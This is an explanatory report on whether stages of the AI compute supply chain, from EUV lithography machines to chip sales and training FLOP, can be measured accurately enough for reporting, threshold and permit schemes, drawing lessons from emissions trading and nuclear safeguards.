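# Which parts of the AI compute supply chain can be measured well enough for permit or reporting schemes

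## What is the AI compute supply chain, and what could a regulator count in it?

The AI compute supply chain is the sequence of firms that turn silicon wafers into chips and use them to perform the calculations behind artificial intelligence. It begins with the makers of chip-manufacturing machines and runs through chip factories, memory makers, chip designers, server assemblers and data-centre operators to the companies that train AI models and sell access to them. "Compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation it does.

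Governments have started to regulate AI through both chips and computation. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most capable AI chips (processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs). The United States in 2023 and the European Union in 2024 included thresholds for training computation in their rules for AI developers. Each of these rules depends on someone being able to count the chips or computation it covers.

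### Why compute attracts regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first to set out in full the case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with the other ingredients of an AI model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm almost for free, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are physical, so two users cannot use the same capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can shut a user out by disconnecting it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips together, with a building and a power supply to match. Only a few suppliers make the chips. The paper also states, "Computational power can be easily measured, reported, and verified."

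Cloud billing already produces some of the records a regulator would want. Most AI developers rent their chips, and a cloud company has to know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, before it can send an invoice. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large jobs.

They qualify that claim in a footnote, conceding that the field has not fully standardised its measures of training compute. They also point out that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so finding one on a satellite image does not show that it is used for AI. Other doubts concern whether compute is the right quantity to regulate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months, so a fixed amount of computation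 produces a more capable model each year. Some specialised biological models need very little compute to begin with. These are serious objections to the policy, but a scheme can also fail earlier if nobody can produce the figure it requires.

The argument from concentration has held up best. As *The Closing Window* (2026) restates it, new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources, and inspectors would have fewer facilities to watch. The paper also urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, which implies that it might become less so.

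### Down the chain

The supply chain is narrowest at its first link, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) confirms that the Dutch company ASML is their only manufacturer. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives figures of 17 machines and €4.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. At these volumes, one clerk could keep a register of the machines. The main buyers of lithography systems include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

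The register would be a poor guide to AI chip production, though, because the same machines also print phone processors and ordinary memory. Output also varies by model and can change after delivery. ASML's current model handles 230 wafers an hour and its successor will handle 260, and Tom's Hardware describes a growing trade in upgrades for installed machines. The register would also miss Chinese chipmakers, because export controls bar them from buying EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think high-end chips could be made without EUV, but considerably less efficiently.

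The next stage is fabrication, where the natural unit to count is the wafer, the silicon disc that a factory processes and then cuts into chips. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to figures from the market tracker TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The top ten firms together had 96.5%. These shares cover all kinds of chips, and production of advanced chips has been more concentrated. In 2020, TSMC did roughly 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung did the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. TSMC's sales in the 2026 quarter included chips for both AI servers and Apple's new iPhones, so a regulator would need its wafer total broken down by product.

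An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit in the same package as the processor. Three companies dominate DRAM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), citing Counterpoint Research, puts Samsung at 38% of revenue, SK hynix at 29% and Micron at 21%, with China's CXMT fourth at 9%. In HBM, SK hynix led in the HBM3E generation, but Counterpoint expects Samsung to hold the largest share next year, as ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports.

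These figures come from market researchers and can be inconsistent. For CXMT's share in the second quarter of 2026, ITHome gives 10% and Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) gives 7%, though both cite Counterpoint. Revenue is also an unreliable measure of quantity. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times its level a year earlier, and Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to prices. A regulator would want the number of stacks or gigabytes, which memory makers know but do not routinely publish.

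Packaging joins the processor to its memory, and the finished package is sold as an AI chip. Few companies design and sell these chips. Nvidia is by far the largest, followed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Cambricon is a smaller Chinese supplier. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a secondary graphic, puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the computing capacity that the five largest shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Google at about a fifth. It adds different chips together using a unit called the "H100-equivalent". Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the most detailed open estimates of AI hardware, defines this unit in *AI Chip Sales* as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. On that measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as 2.3 million H100s.

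A regulator that counts chips needs to define what one chip is and who produces it. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. He was counting pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI records three million. The producer can also be unclear. Google designs the broad architecture of the TPU, Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google then buys them from Broadcom. A law that placed a duty on "the manufacturer" could apply to any of the three.

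Most Nvidia chips then go to another firm, such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds them into servers. Nvidia records the sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be the server builder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that there is a lag while the server is built, and that it takes weeks or months more before the chips are running in a data centre.

A regulator could count chips again at the data centre, or count megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the four largest owners of AI compute at the end of 2025. Those four and Oracle, usually called the hyperscalers, accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The rest came from smaller cloud companies, Chinese buyers and many others.

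The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Cloud companies rent out this capacity by the chip-hour. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again, so the smaller company, Microsoft and the final customer could all honestly report the same chip.

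Developers are at the end of the chain, and they use compute to train models and to run them for users (inference). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers had available in December 2025. The median estimates run from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, and total about 6.1 million. Google DeepMind's range is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A rule about final training runs would therefore cover only a small part of even a leading developer's compute use.

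### Stocks, flows and one multiplication

Every link in the supply chain has both stocks and flows. Stocks are quantities that exist at a moment, such as chips owned or megawatts installed. Flows build up over a period, such as chips sold in a quarter or electricity used in a month.

| Link | Stock | Flow | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | EUV machines in use | machines sold per quarter | ASML, chip factories |
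| Fabrication | wafer capacity | wafers finished per month | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC |
| Memory | HBM in inventory | HBM shipped per quarter | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Chip sale | chips owned | chips sold per quarter | chip designers, buyers |
| Data centre | megawatts installed | megawatt-hours used | operators, electricity suppliers |
| Cloud rental | chips under contract | chip-hours billed | cloud companies |
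| Training and inference | peak speed available | operations performed | developers, cloud companies |

In principle, the stock of chips can be calculated by adding up past flows, such as sales, and subtracting the chips that have left service. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI compute by adding up several years of sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the resulting figure, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, to January 2026. The estimate does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI thinks this makes little difference while sales are growing so fast, which seems right for now, but it will matter more if growth slows.

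Computation itself can be measured in FLOP/s or FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that AI training mostly uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster can compute, while total FLOP measures how much computation it has done. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

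One multiplication connects hardware to a training run. Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and run them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). No workload keeps a chip at its peak the whole time, so assume a utilisation of 40%:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The first two factors describe the hardware. Their product, 10^20 FLOP/s, is the level above which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report a computing cluster. The other two factors describe how the operator used the hardware. This cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on the third day, and 10^26 FLOP, the executive order's threshold for models, on the 29th. A regulator who knows only the number of chips can calculate the most that the owner could have computed, but would need the run time and utilisation from the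 operator's logs to calculate the actual amount.

An outsider can also roughly estimate the size of the same cluster from its power consumption. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw about 128 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

A law would need to define two of these terms precisely. A chip's peak speed in FLOP/s depends on the number format, and it usually doubles when the width of the numbers halves, as from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. Most published estimates of "training compute" cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This difference in definition is in addition to any error in the estimates.

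### What each instrument asks of the data

A statistical survey is the least demanding instrument, because a statistics office can work from a sample, publish a range and correct it later, and no firm gains or loses by the error. Epoch AI's sales estimates, most of which have 90% intervals about a factor of two wide, are already accurate enough for this purpose. They are enough to establish that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years.

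A reporting duty requires certain firms to report a quantity to an authority but does not limit that quantity. The law must specify who reports and in what unit, and the authority needs a way to detect firms that fail to report. Executive Order 14110 called for reports on the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to implement the order's reporting duties, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

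With a threshold, the quantity decides whether other duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must then test it, secure it and report serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter for closer scrutiny. Measurements need to be accurate only near the threshold. If an estimate of the run above could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure would lie between 1.6 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the run would be over both thresholds anywhere in that range.

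A firm that needs a licence for an activity must get permission before it acts, so the authority has to work from a forecast of the run or the purchase. It must also be able to find firms that went ahead without asking. Caps on cumulative quantity add to the burden, because officials need a running total for every buyer, including resales and transfers. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, combined export licences with caps on the cumulative computing power that each company and each country could receive, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes.

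Tradable permits require the most accurate measurement. A firm must hold one permit for every unit it uses, as power stations in an emissions market do for every tonne of carbon dioxide, and it can buy more permits or sell any surplus. Because every unit has a price, a measurement error at any level of use moves money between competitors. Uncertainty therefore matters even for the run that was safely over both thresholds. Its compute could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer's bill could vary by a factor of about four.

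## How good must a measurement be before a legal duty can rest on it?

How good a measurement must be depends on the legal duty that rests on it. Emissions markets and nuclear safeguards have both needed rules that set how much measurement error is acceptable, and experience with them suggests eight criteria for judging any measure of compute.

The measure needs a defined unit, so that two competent people counting the same thing get the same answer. Accuracy is the error that remains once the unit is settled. Random error scatters around the true value and partly cancels when many figures are added, while bias pushes every figure the same way and doesn't cancel. Coverage is the share of firms, sites or units that are counted, out of all those that should be. Even accurate reports are of limited use if some firms never file.

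Verification means someone other than the reporting firm checks the figure. Resistance to falsification is a separate criterion, because a careful verifier can still approve a record that the firm altered earlier. The authority must also receive the figure in time to act on it, at a cost proportionate to the stakes. The last criterion is validity, meaning that the figure tracks what the rule exists to control, which even an exact count can fail to do.

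The four main instruments make roughly these demands:

| Criterion | Survey | Threshold | Tradable permit | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | can change between editions | fixed in law | fixed, and every unit interchangeable | acceptable to rival states |
| Accuracy | a factor of two may do | tight only near the threshold | a few per cent at every level | small beside the amount that matters |
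| Coverage | a sample | every firm near or above the threshold | every firm using the quantity | undeclared sites as well |
| Verification | occasional | mainly near the threshold | every report | inspectors from outside the country |
| Timeliness | a year late is tolerable | before the duty begins | by the settlement date | before a violator could use what it diverted |
| Motive to falsify | weak | strong near the threshold | present at every level | strong, with a state's resources behind it |
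| Cost | one office | moderate, on few firms | high, on all firms | high, on governments and operators |
| Validity | users can allow for flaws | flaws put the wrong firms under the duty | flaws put the wrong price on each unit | flaws hide the danger |

### The zone of doubt around a threshold

Suppose a developer reports a value R, and the true value may differ from it by a fraction e of R in either direction. The truth then lies between R(1 − e) and R(1 + e). The run is certainly above a threshold T only if the lower end of that range is above T, which means R > T/(1 − e). It is certainly below only if the upper end is below T, which means R < T/(1 + e). Any report between those two values leaves the question open:

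T/(1 + e) ≤ R ≤ T/(1 − e)

The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers accept a 30% margin of error. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this margin gives a zone of doubt from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the zone would widen to between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. An error of 5% would narrow it to between about 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25.

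Firms outside the 30% zone have no grounds to dispute which side of the threshold they fall on. The earlier 100,000-chip run, for example, used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times the zone's upper limit. How much trouble a given error causes therefore depends on how many developers train models close to the threshold. A legislature can reduce that number by choosing a threshold where few models fall, or by requiring a simple report from 5 × 10^24 FLOP and imposing the heavier duties only at 10^25.

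The law can also decide whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. Suppose it compares the upper end of each developer's range with the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30% error is covered, because the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. If it improves its records until the error is 5%, the upper end falls to 9.45 × 10^24 and the duty no longer applies. Under this rule, only firms near the threshold benefit from paying for better measurement.

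The formula assumes that errors are honest, but a developer just above the threshold has an incentive to choose whichever defensible estimate of utilisation gives the lowest result. The formula also leaves out validity. How well training compute indicates capability could be a larger problem than how accurately it is measured. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, then after three years a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. That sixteenfold change in what the threshold represents is far larger than a 30% measurement error.

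Under tradable permits, a measurement error changes what a developer pays even if its compute is far from any threshold. At a hypothetical price of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, a 30% error would raise or lower the same developer's bill by about $9 million. Across a whole market, independent errors partly cancel. If 100 firms of equal size each have a random error of 10%, the error in their total is about 1%. Frontier AI has few large developers, and with five firms the error is about 4.5%. If all of them used the same flawed formula for utilisation, the errors it caused would not cancel.

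### What emissions markets demand

The EU Emissions Trading System uses tradable permits for carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sorts the measuring methods into tiers, each with a maximum permissible uncertainty. For most fuels, an operator must know the amount burned over the year to within 7.5% at tier 1, 5% at tier 2, 2.5% at tier 3 and 1.5% at tier 4. For operators that measure carbon dioxide directly in the chimney, the limits are 10%, 7.5%, 5% and 2.5%. Operators must show with 95% confidence that the true figure falls within these limits.

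Larger emitters face stricter tiers. Category A installations emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year, category B up to 500,000 and category C more than that. Categories B and C start from the highest tier for their main fuels, while category A has lower minimum tiers. An operator can drop a tier or two if it shows that the stricter method is technically infeasible or would cost more than the improvement is worth.

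A private verifier then checks each annual report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the materiality level at 5% of reported emissions for categories A and B and 2% for category C. The consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2025) defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error beyond the uncertainty that the monitoring rules already permit. The materiality level therefore applies to mistakes such as a forgotten boiler, not to the permitted imprecision of a fuel meter. Operators have to correct any mistakes the verifier points out, whatever their size, so the materiality level matters for those left uncorrected.

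A stricter percentage threshold can still allow a larger error in tonnes, and plants pay by the tonne. At a plant that emits 1 million tonnes, a 2% error is 20,000 tonnes, while a 5% error at a plant that emits 40,000 tonnes is only 2,000. The definition of a material misstatement partly deals with this, because it also includes errors below the threshold that could change how the authority treats the report.

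The American rules for power plants put more weight on the instrument. Under Part 75 of the federal air regulations, which supports the trading of sulphur dioxide allowances, most large coal plants measure their chimney gases continuously. A testing team periodically brings its own reference equipment and takes at least nine paired readings. Let d be the average difference between the reference and the plant's monitor, and c the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around d. The relative accuracy is

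(|d| + |c|) ÷ average reference reading × 100%

and it must not exceed 10.0%, according to the text of the rule reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. The test penalises both an average error and erratic readings.

For example, a monitor that averages 475 parts per million when the reference equipment averages 500, with c equal to 10, has a relative accuracy of (25 + 10)/500, or 7.0%, so it passes. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance, *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), a flow monitor at 7.5% or better goes a year before its next test, while one between 7.5% and 10% must be retested within half a year, so a more accurate monitor saves its operator money on testing.

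The same monitor also fails the bias test, because its average shortfall of 25 is larger than the 10 that chance could explain. The plant must multiply its later readings by 1 + 25/475, or about 1.053, until the next successful test. The rule makes no matching reduction for a monitor that reads high. It therefore allows some random error but corrects any systematic error that would let the plant use fewer allowances.

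Gas monitoring depends on a chain of physical standards. Operators calibrate their monitors with bottled gases, and a production site must certify the concentration of each commercial calibration gas to within 2%. Computation has no established equivalent. In principle, a standard workload with a known number of operations could test whether a cluster's logging software counts them correctly.

Monitors also break down, and a plant could profit if its dirtiest hours went unrecorded. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, the federal government's online text, therefore lays down what an operator must enter for each missing hour. For sulphur dioxide the values are:

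| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | the higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | the higher of that average and the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | highest of the last 720 valid hours | same |
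| below 80% | maximum potential concentration | same |

An operator with reliable equipment loses little from a short gap in its data, but one that neglects its monitor is treated as if its plant were running at its dirtiest. EPA describes this as a strong incentive to keep monitors working. The rules were also contentious because they were so strict. After utilities and environmental groups both sued, EPA had to study whether to keep or revise the bias test, the accuracy test and the percentages that trigger substitute data.

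The American greenhouse-gas reporting rule, which requires no allowances, is less strict. When records such as fuel use or gas flow have gaps, the rule requires only the best available estimate, according to the text reprinted by J. J. Keller.

A compute scheme could use the stricter approach, because a chip's peak speed limits how much computation it can do. If the operator of the 100,000-chip cluster had no utilisation records, the authority could assume 100% utilisation and attribute 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP to it instead of 3.1 × 10^26. This would overstate the true figure by a factor of two and a half, but the operator could avoid it by keeping logs. A legal duty can still work with poor data if the law sets a rule for missing data and the firm is able to produce better data.

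### Who should pay the verifier

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's more polluting plants have had to have their emissions audited each year by a private firm that they choose and pay. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor whose reports were inaccurate could lose its certificate. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the readings would usually cost.

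For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the audit arrangement for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Each of those plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. The auditors were paid from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work. An independent agency repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats.

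The same agencies then repeated readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Plants under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

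Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. This suggests the contract mattered more than the auditor's character. The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and bonuses, because it introduced them all together. It also covered only one state, and Duflo and colleagues caution against assuming its results hold elsewhere.

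The conflict of interest found in Gujarat also exists in the EU, where operators hire and pay their carbon verifiers. The EU relies on accreditation to keep those verifiers honest. A compute scheme that copied the EU model would start with the same weakness. Repeat visits would suit some quantities better than others. A second inspector can recount the chips in a building two weeks later, but a finished training run leaves only records to check.

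### Nuclear accounting and the amount that matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) states that absolute assurance is impossible and sets "credible assurances" as the aim.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the significant quantity as its yardstick, roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more work before anyone could use it in a weapon. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.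 Both the quantities and the detection times depend on what a violator could do with the material.

At a plant that handles material in bulk, such as powders or solutions, inspectors draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even with no theft, the result is rarely zero, because every term contains measurement error. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard deviation, σ. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, the loss has to be at least about 3.3σ.

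This is a serious limitation at a large plant. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1% when a reprocessing plant closes its plutonium balance. For a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year, that is 80 kilograms, so a yearly balance would reliably reveal only a loss of about 264 kilograms or more, or 33 significant quantities. A standard deviation of 1% means a 95% range of about 2%, which is close to the strictest carbon tiers but far too wide to reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore have to add seals, cameras and more frequent balances.

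Aggregate counts of AI chips would have the same problem. A one per cent error in Epoch AI's world estimate of 15 million H100-equivalents would be 150,000, more than the 100,000-chip cluster, so a treaty could not rely on totals to detect a hidden cluster of that size. Chips have an advantage over plutonium solution because they are separate objects. Nuclear inspectors count and identify intact fuel assemblies one by one instead of estimating their total from a material balance, and inspectors could do the same for chips with serial numbers. Total FLOP has no such units to inspect and is closer to the bulk material.

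Nuclear rules also define precisely when material enters and leaves the accounts. Full safeguards begin once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so ore in a mine falls outside them. They can end when the material has been consumed or become practically irrecoverable. A chip register would also need to define when a chip enters and leaves it. For instance, a chip might enter as a finished package and leave when there is proof it has been destroyed.

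The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a state's declaration, meaning whether the declared material is accurately reported, and its completeness, meaning whether all material was declared. Its experience suggests that completeness is harder to establish, even for an inspectorate with decades of practice. The distinction became pressing in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with full safeguards agreements. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states provide more information and access. Hiroshima for Peace reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic the agency could conclude for only 72 countries that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still assessing whether undeclared material existed in another 60, and for 45 without an Additional Protocol it drew a conclusion only about declared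 material.

### Permits when the regulator sees only part of the quantity

A regulator may be able to count equipment without knowing how heavily the owner uses it. Juan-Pablo Montero analysed this case in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions* (2005), prompted by a permit scheme for boilers and furnaces in Santiago, Chile. In his model, the regulator can observe each plant's pollution-control technology but not its output or emissions. He compares tradable permits with a single standard for all plants.

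Trading saves money because plants that can cut pollution cheaply make more of the cuts, but it can increase emissions if the plants that run most make the smallest cuts. For example, if two plants each emit 1 kilogram an hour without controls, and one runs 8,000 hours a year and the other 2,000, a standard that halves both rates leaves total emissions of 5,000 kilograms a year. If the plants can trade permits for hourly rates, the busier plant might buy permits and cut its rate by only 20% while the other cuts by 80%. The combined hourly rate would be the same as under the standard, but the yearly total would rise to 6,800 kilograms. If the busier plant cut by 80% and the other by 20%, the total would fall to 3,200 kilograms.

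Montero concludes that standards can be a better policy than permits, although permits retain their cost advantage. He also finds that the combination of the two that maximises welfare is often permits alone, but almost never standards alone. In Santiago, he found that the cost savings from permits outweighed a moderate rise in emissions.

The same arithmetic applies to a permit for each AI chip if the authority can't see utilisation. Suppose two companies hold 100,000 permits each, and one keeps its chips 50% busy and the other 20%. Together they do the work of 70,000 fully used chips. If the busier company buys 60,000 permits from the other, the total rises to 88,000, or 26% more computation from the same number of permits. The busier company is likely to be the buyer, since a company that can keep its chips busy will usually pay more for permits.

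The cap has limited the number of chips, and the chips are in better use, but it has allowed more computation, which is a failure only if the scheme was meant to limit computation. A ceiling of 120,000 permits per company would hold the total to 76,000, but it would leave more chips with the company that uses them less.

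## How well can the production of AI chips be counted?

The companies that make AI chips can count them almost exactly, but outsiders' estimates are often wrong by tens of per cent.

A chip factory records how many wafers enter production and how many come out. It then tests the dies on each wafer (a die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip, or part of one) to find the ones that work. The packaging plant records how many working dies and memory stacks it receives and how many finished packages pass their final tests. Designers put serial numbers on their data-centre chips and invoice customers for them. An auditor with all these records could count a quarter's production with little error beyond clerical mistakes.

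Very little data on AI chip production is public. Customs data don't fill the gap because, as the trade-data site World Trade Atlas points out, the product codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies and can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips. Epoch AI combines customs records with production data to estimate where chips end up, and its *AI chips* page puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. But outsiders start mainly from company accounts when they estimate how many chips exist.

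### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI compute every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains how Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price to get a chip count. The count depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), which would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

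Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the method. When its chief executive gave the Blackwell count that came to 3 million packages, he also said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers. Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million Blackwells and 4.3 million Hoppers. Its Blackwell figure was 15% below Nvidia's, but its combined total was only about 2% below, perhaps because Epoch AI had assigned some revenue to the wrong generation. The check is not fully independent. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a pricing bug in January 2026, saw that the corrected Hopper count exceeded Nvidia's disclosure, and raised its price assumptions to lower the count.

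Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so they report no comparable sales revenue. For Google, Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to TPUs. It must then estimate each TPU's production cost and Broadcom's margin, which gives a price between $9,800 and $14,700 for the seventh generation. It also needs to know which generation Google was buying in each quarter. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the mix of generations and Broadcom's margins, its count of TPUs rose by 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%.

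Estimates of chip production can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million of these chips, based on evidence about two large data-centre sites. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and Epoch AI suggests a margin of perhaps 10% for this ambiguity and for the date of the count.

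The table gives the fourth quarter of 2025, using Voronoi's figures for the five largest designers and Epoch AI's for Cambricon.

| Designer | Estimated shipments, H100-equivalents | Best public evidence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | quarterly AI revenue, occasional chip counts | prices and mix of models |
| Google | 976,000 | Broadcom's AI revenue | Google's share, prices and mix |
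| AMD | 226,000 | data-centre revenue | division between AI chips and other processors |
| Amazon | 221,000 | one cumulative count | timing, newer and older models |
| Huawei | 132,000 | analysts' estimates | number of chips |
| Cambricon | about 29,000 in all of 2025 | units produced and sold, in its annual report | speed of each chip |

Epoch AI estimates that the designers it tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to about 20 million. For Google, its figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, double the capacity of the previous quarter. It also finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. A nine-month-old quarterly figure therefore understates current sales by a factor of about two, which is as wide as most of Epoch AI's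 error ranges.

These figures leave out some chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips. Epoch AI thinks everything it omits is probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, though it describes its research on these companies as fairly shallow.

Sales figures also leave out chips that have been made but not yet sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate data on chip components. Earlier that year, American export restrictions had left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a slower model made for China. A scheme based on production would have counted both stockpiles as soon as the chips left the packaging line, without waiting for Nvidia to sell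 them.

### From wafers to chips

Outsiders can also start at the factory and estimate how many chips come from a batch of wafers. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Advanced wafers are 300 mm across, and if the outer 3 mm is unusable, d is 294 mm. The H100's die is about 814 mm², according to the technology blog youngju.dev (2026). The formula then gives 83.4 − 22.9, or about 60 dies.

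Some of those dies have defects. In a simple model, the share without any is e^(−defect density × area), so with 0.1 defects per square centimetre only 44% of H100 dies would be flawless. Real yields can be higher, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Epoch AI uses 50% to 85% as the typical range for advanced dies and 95% to 99% for the mature packaging process that the H100 uses. On those figures, 10,000 wafers would produce between

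10,000 × 60 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 285,000 chips

and

10,000 × 60 × 0.85 × 0.99 ≈ 505,000 chips.

Nearly all of this spread comes from die yield. The count also depends on which chip the wafers are used for. A Blackwell package contains two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, so the same wafers would make roughly half as many Blackwell packages as packages with one die of that size.

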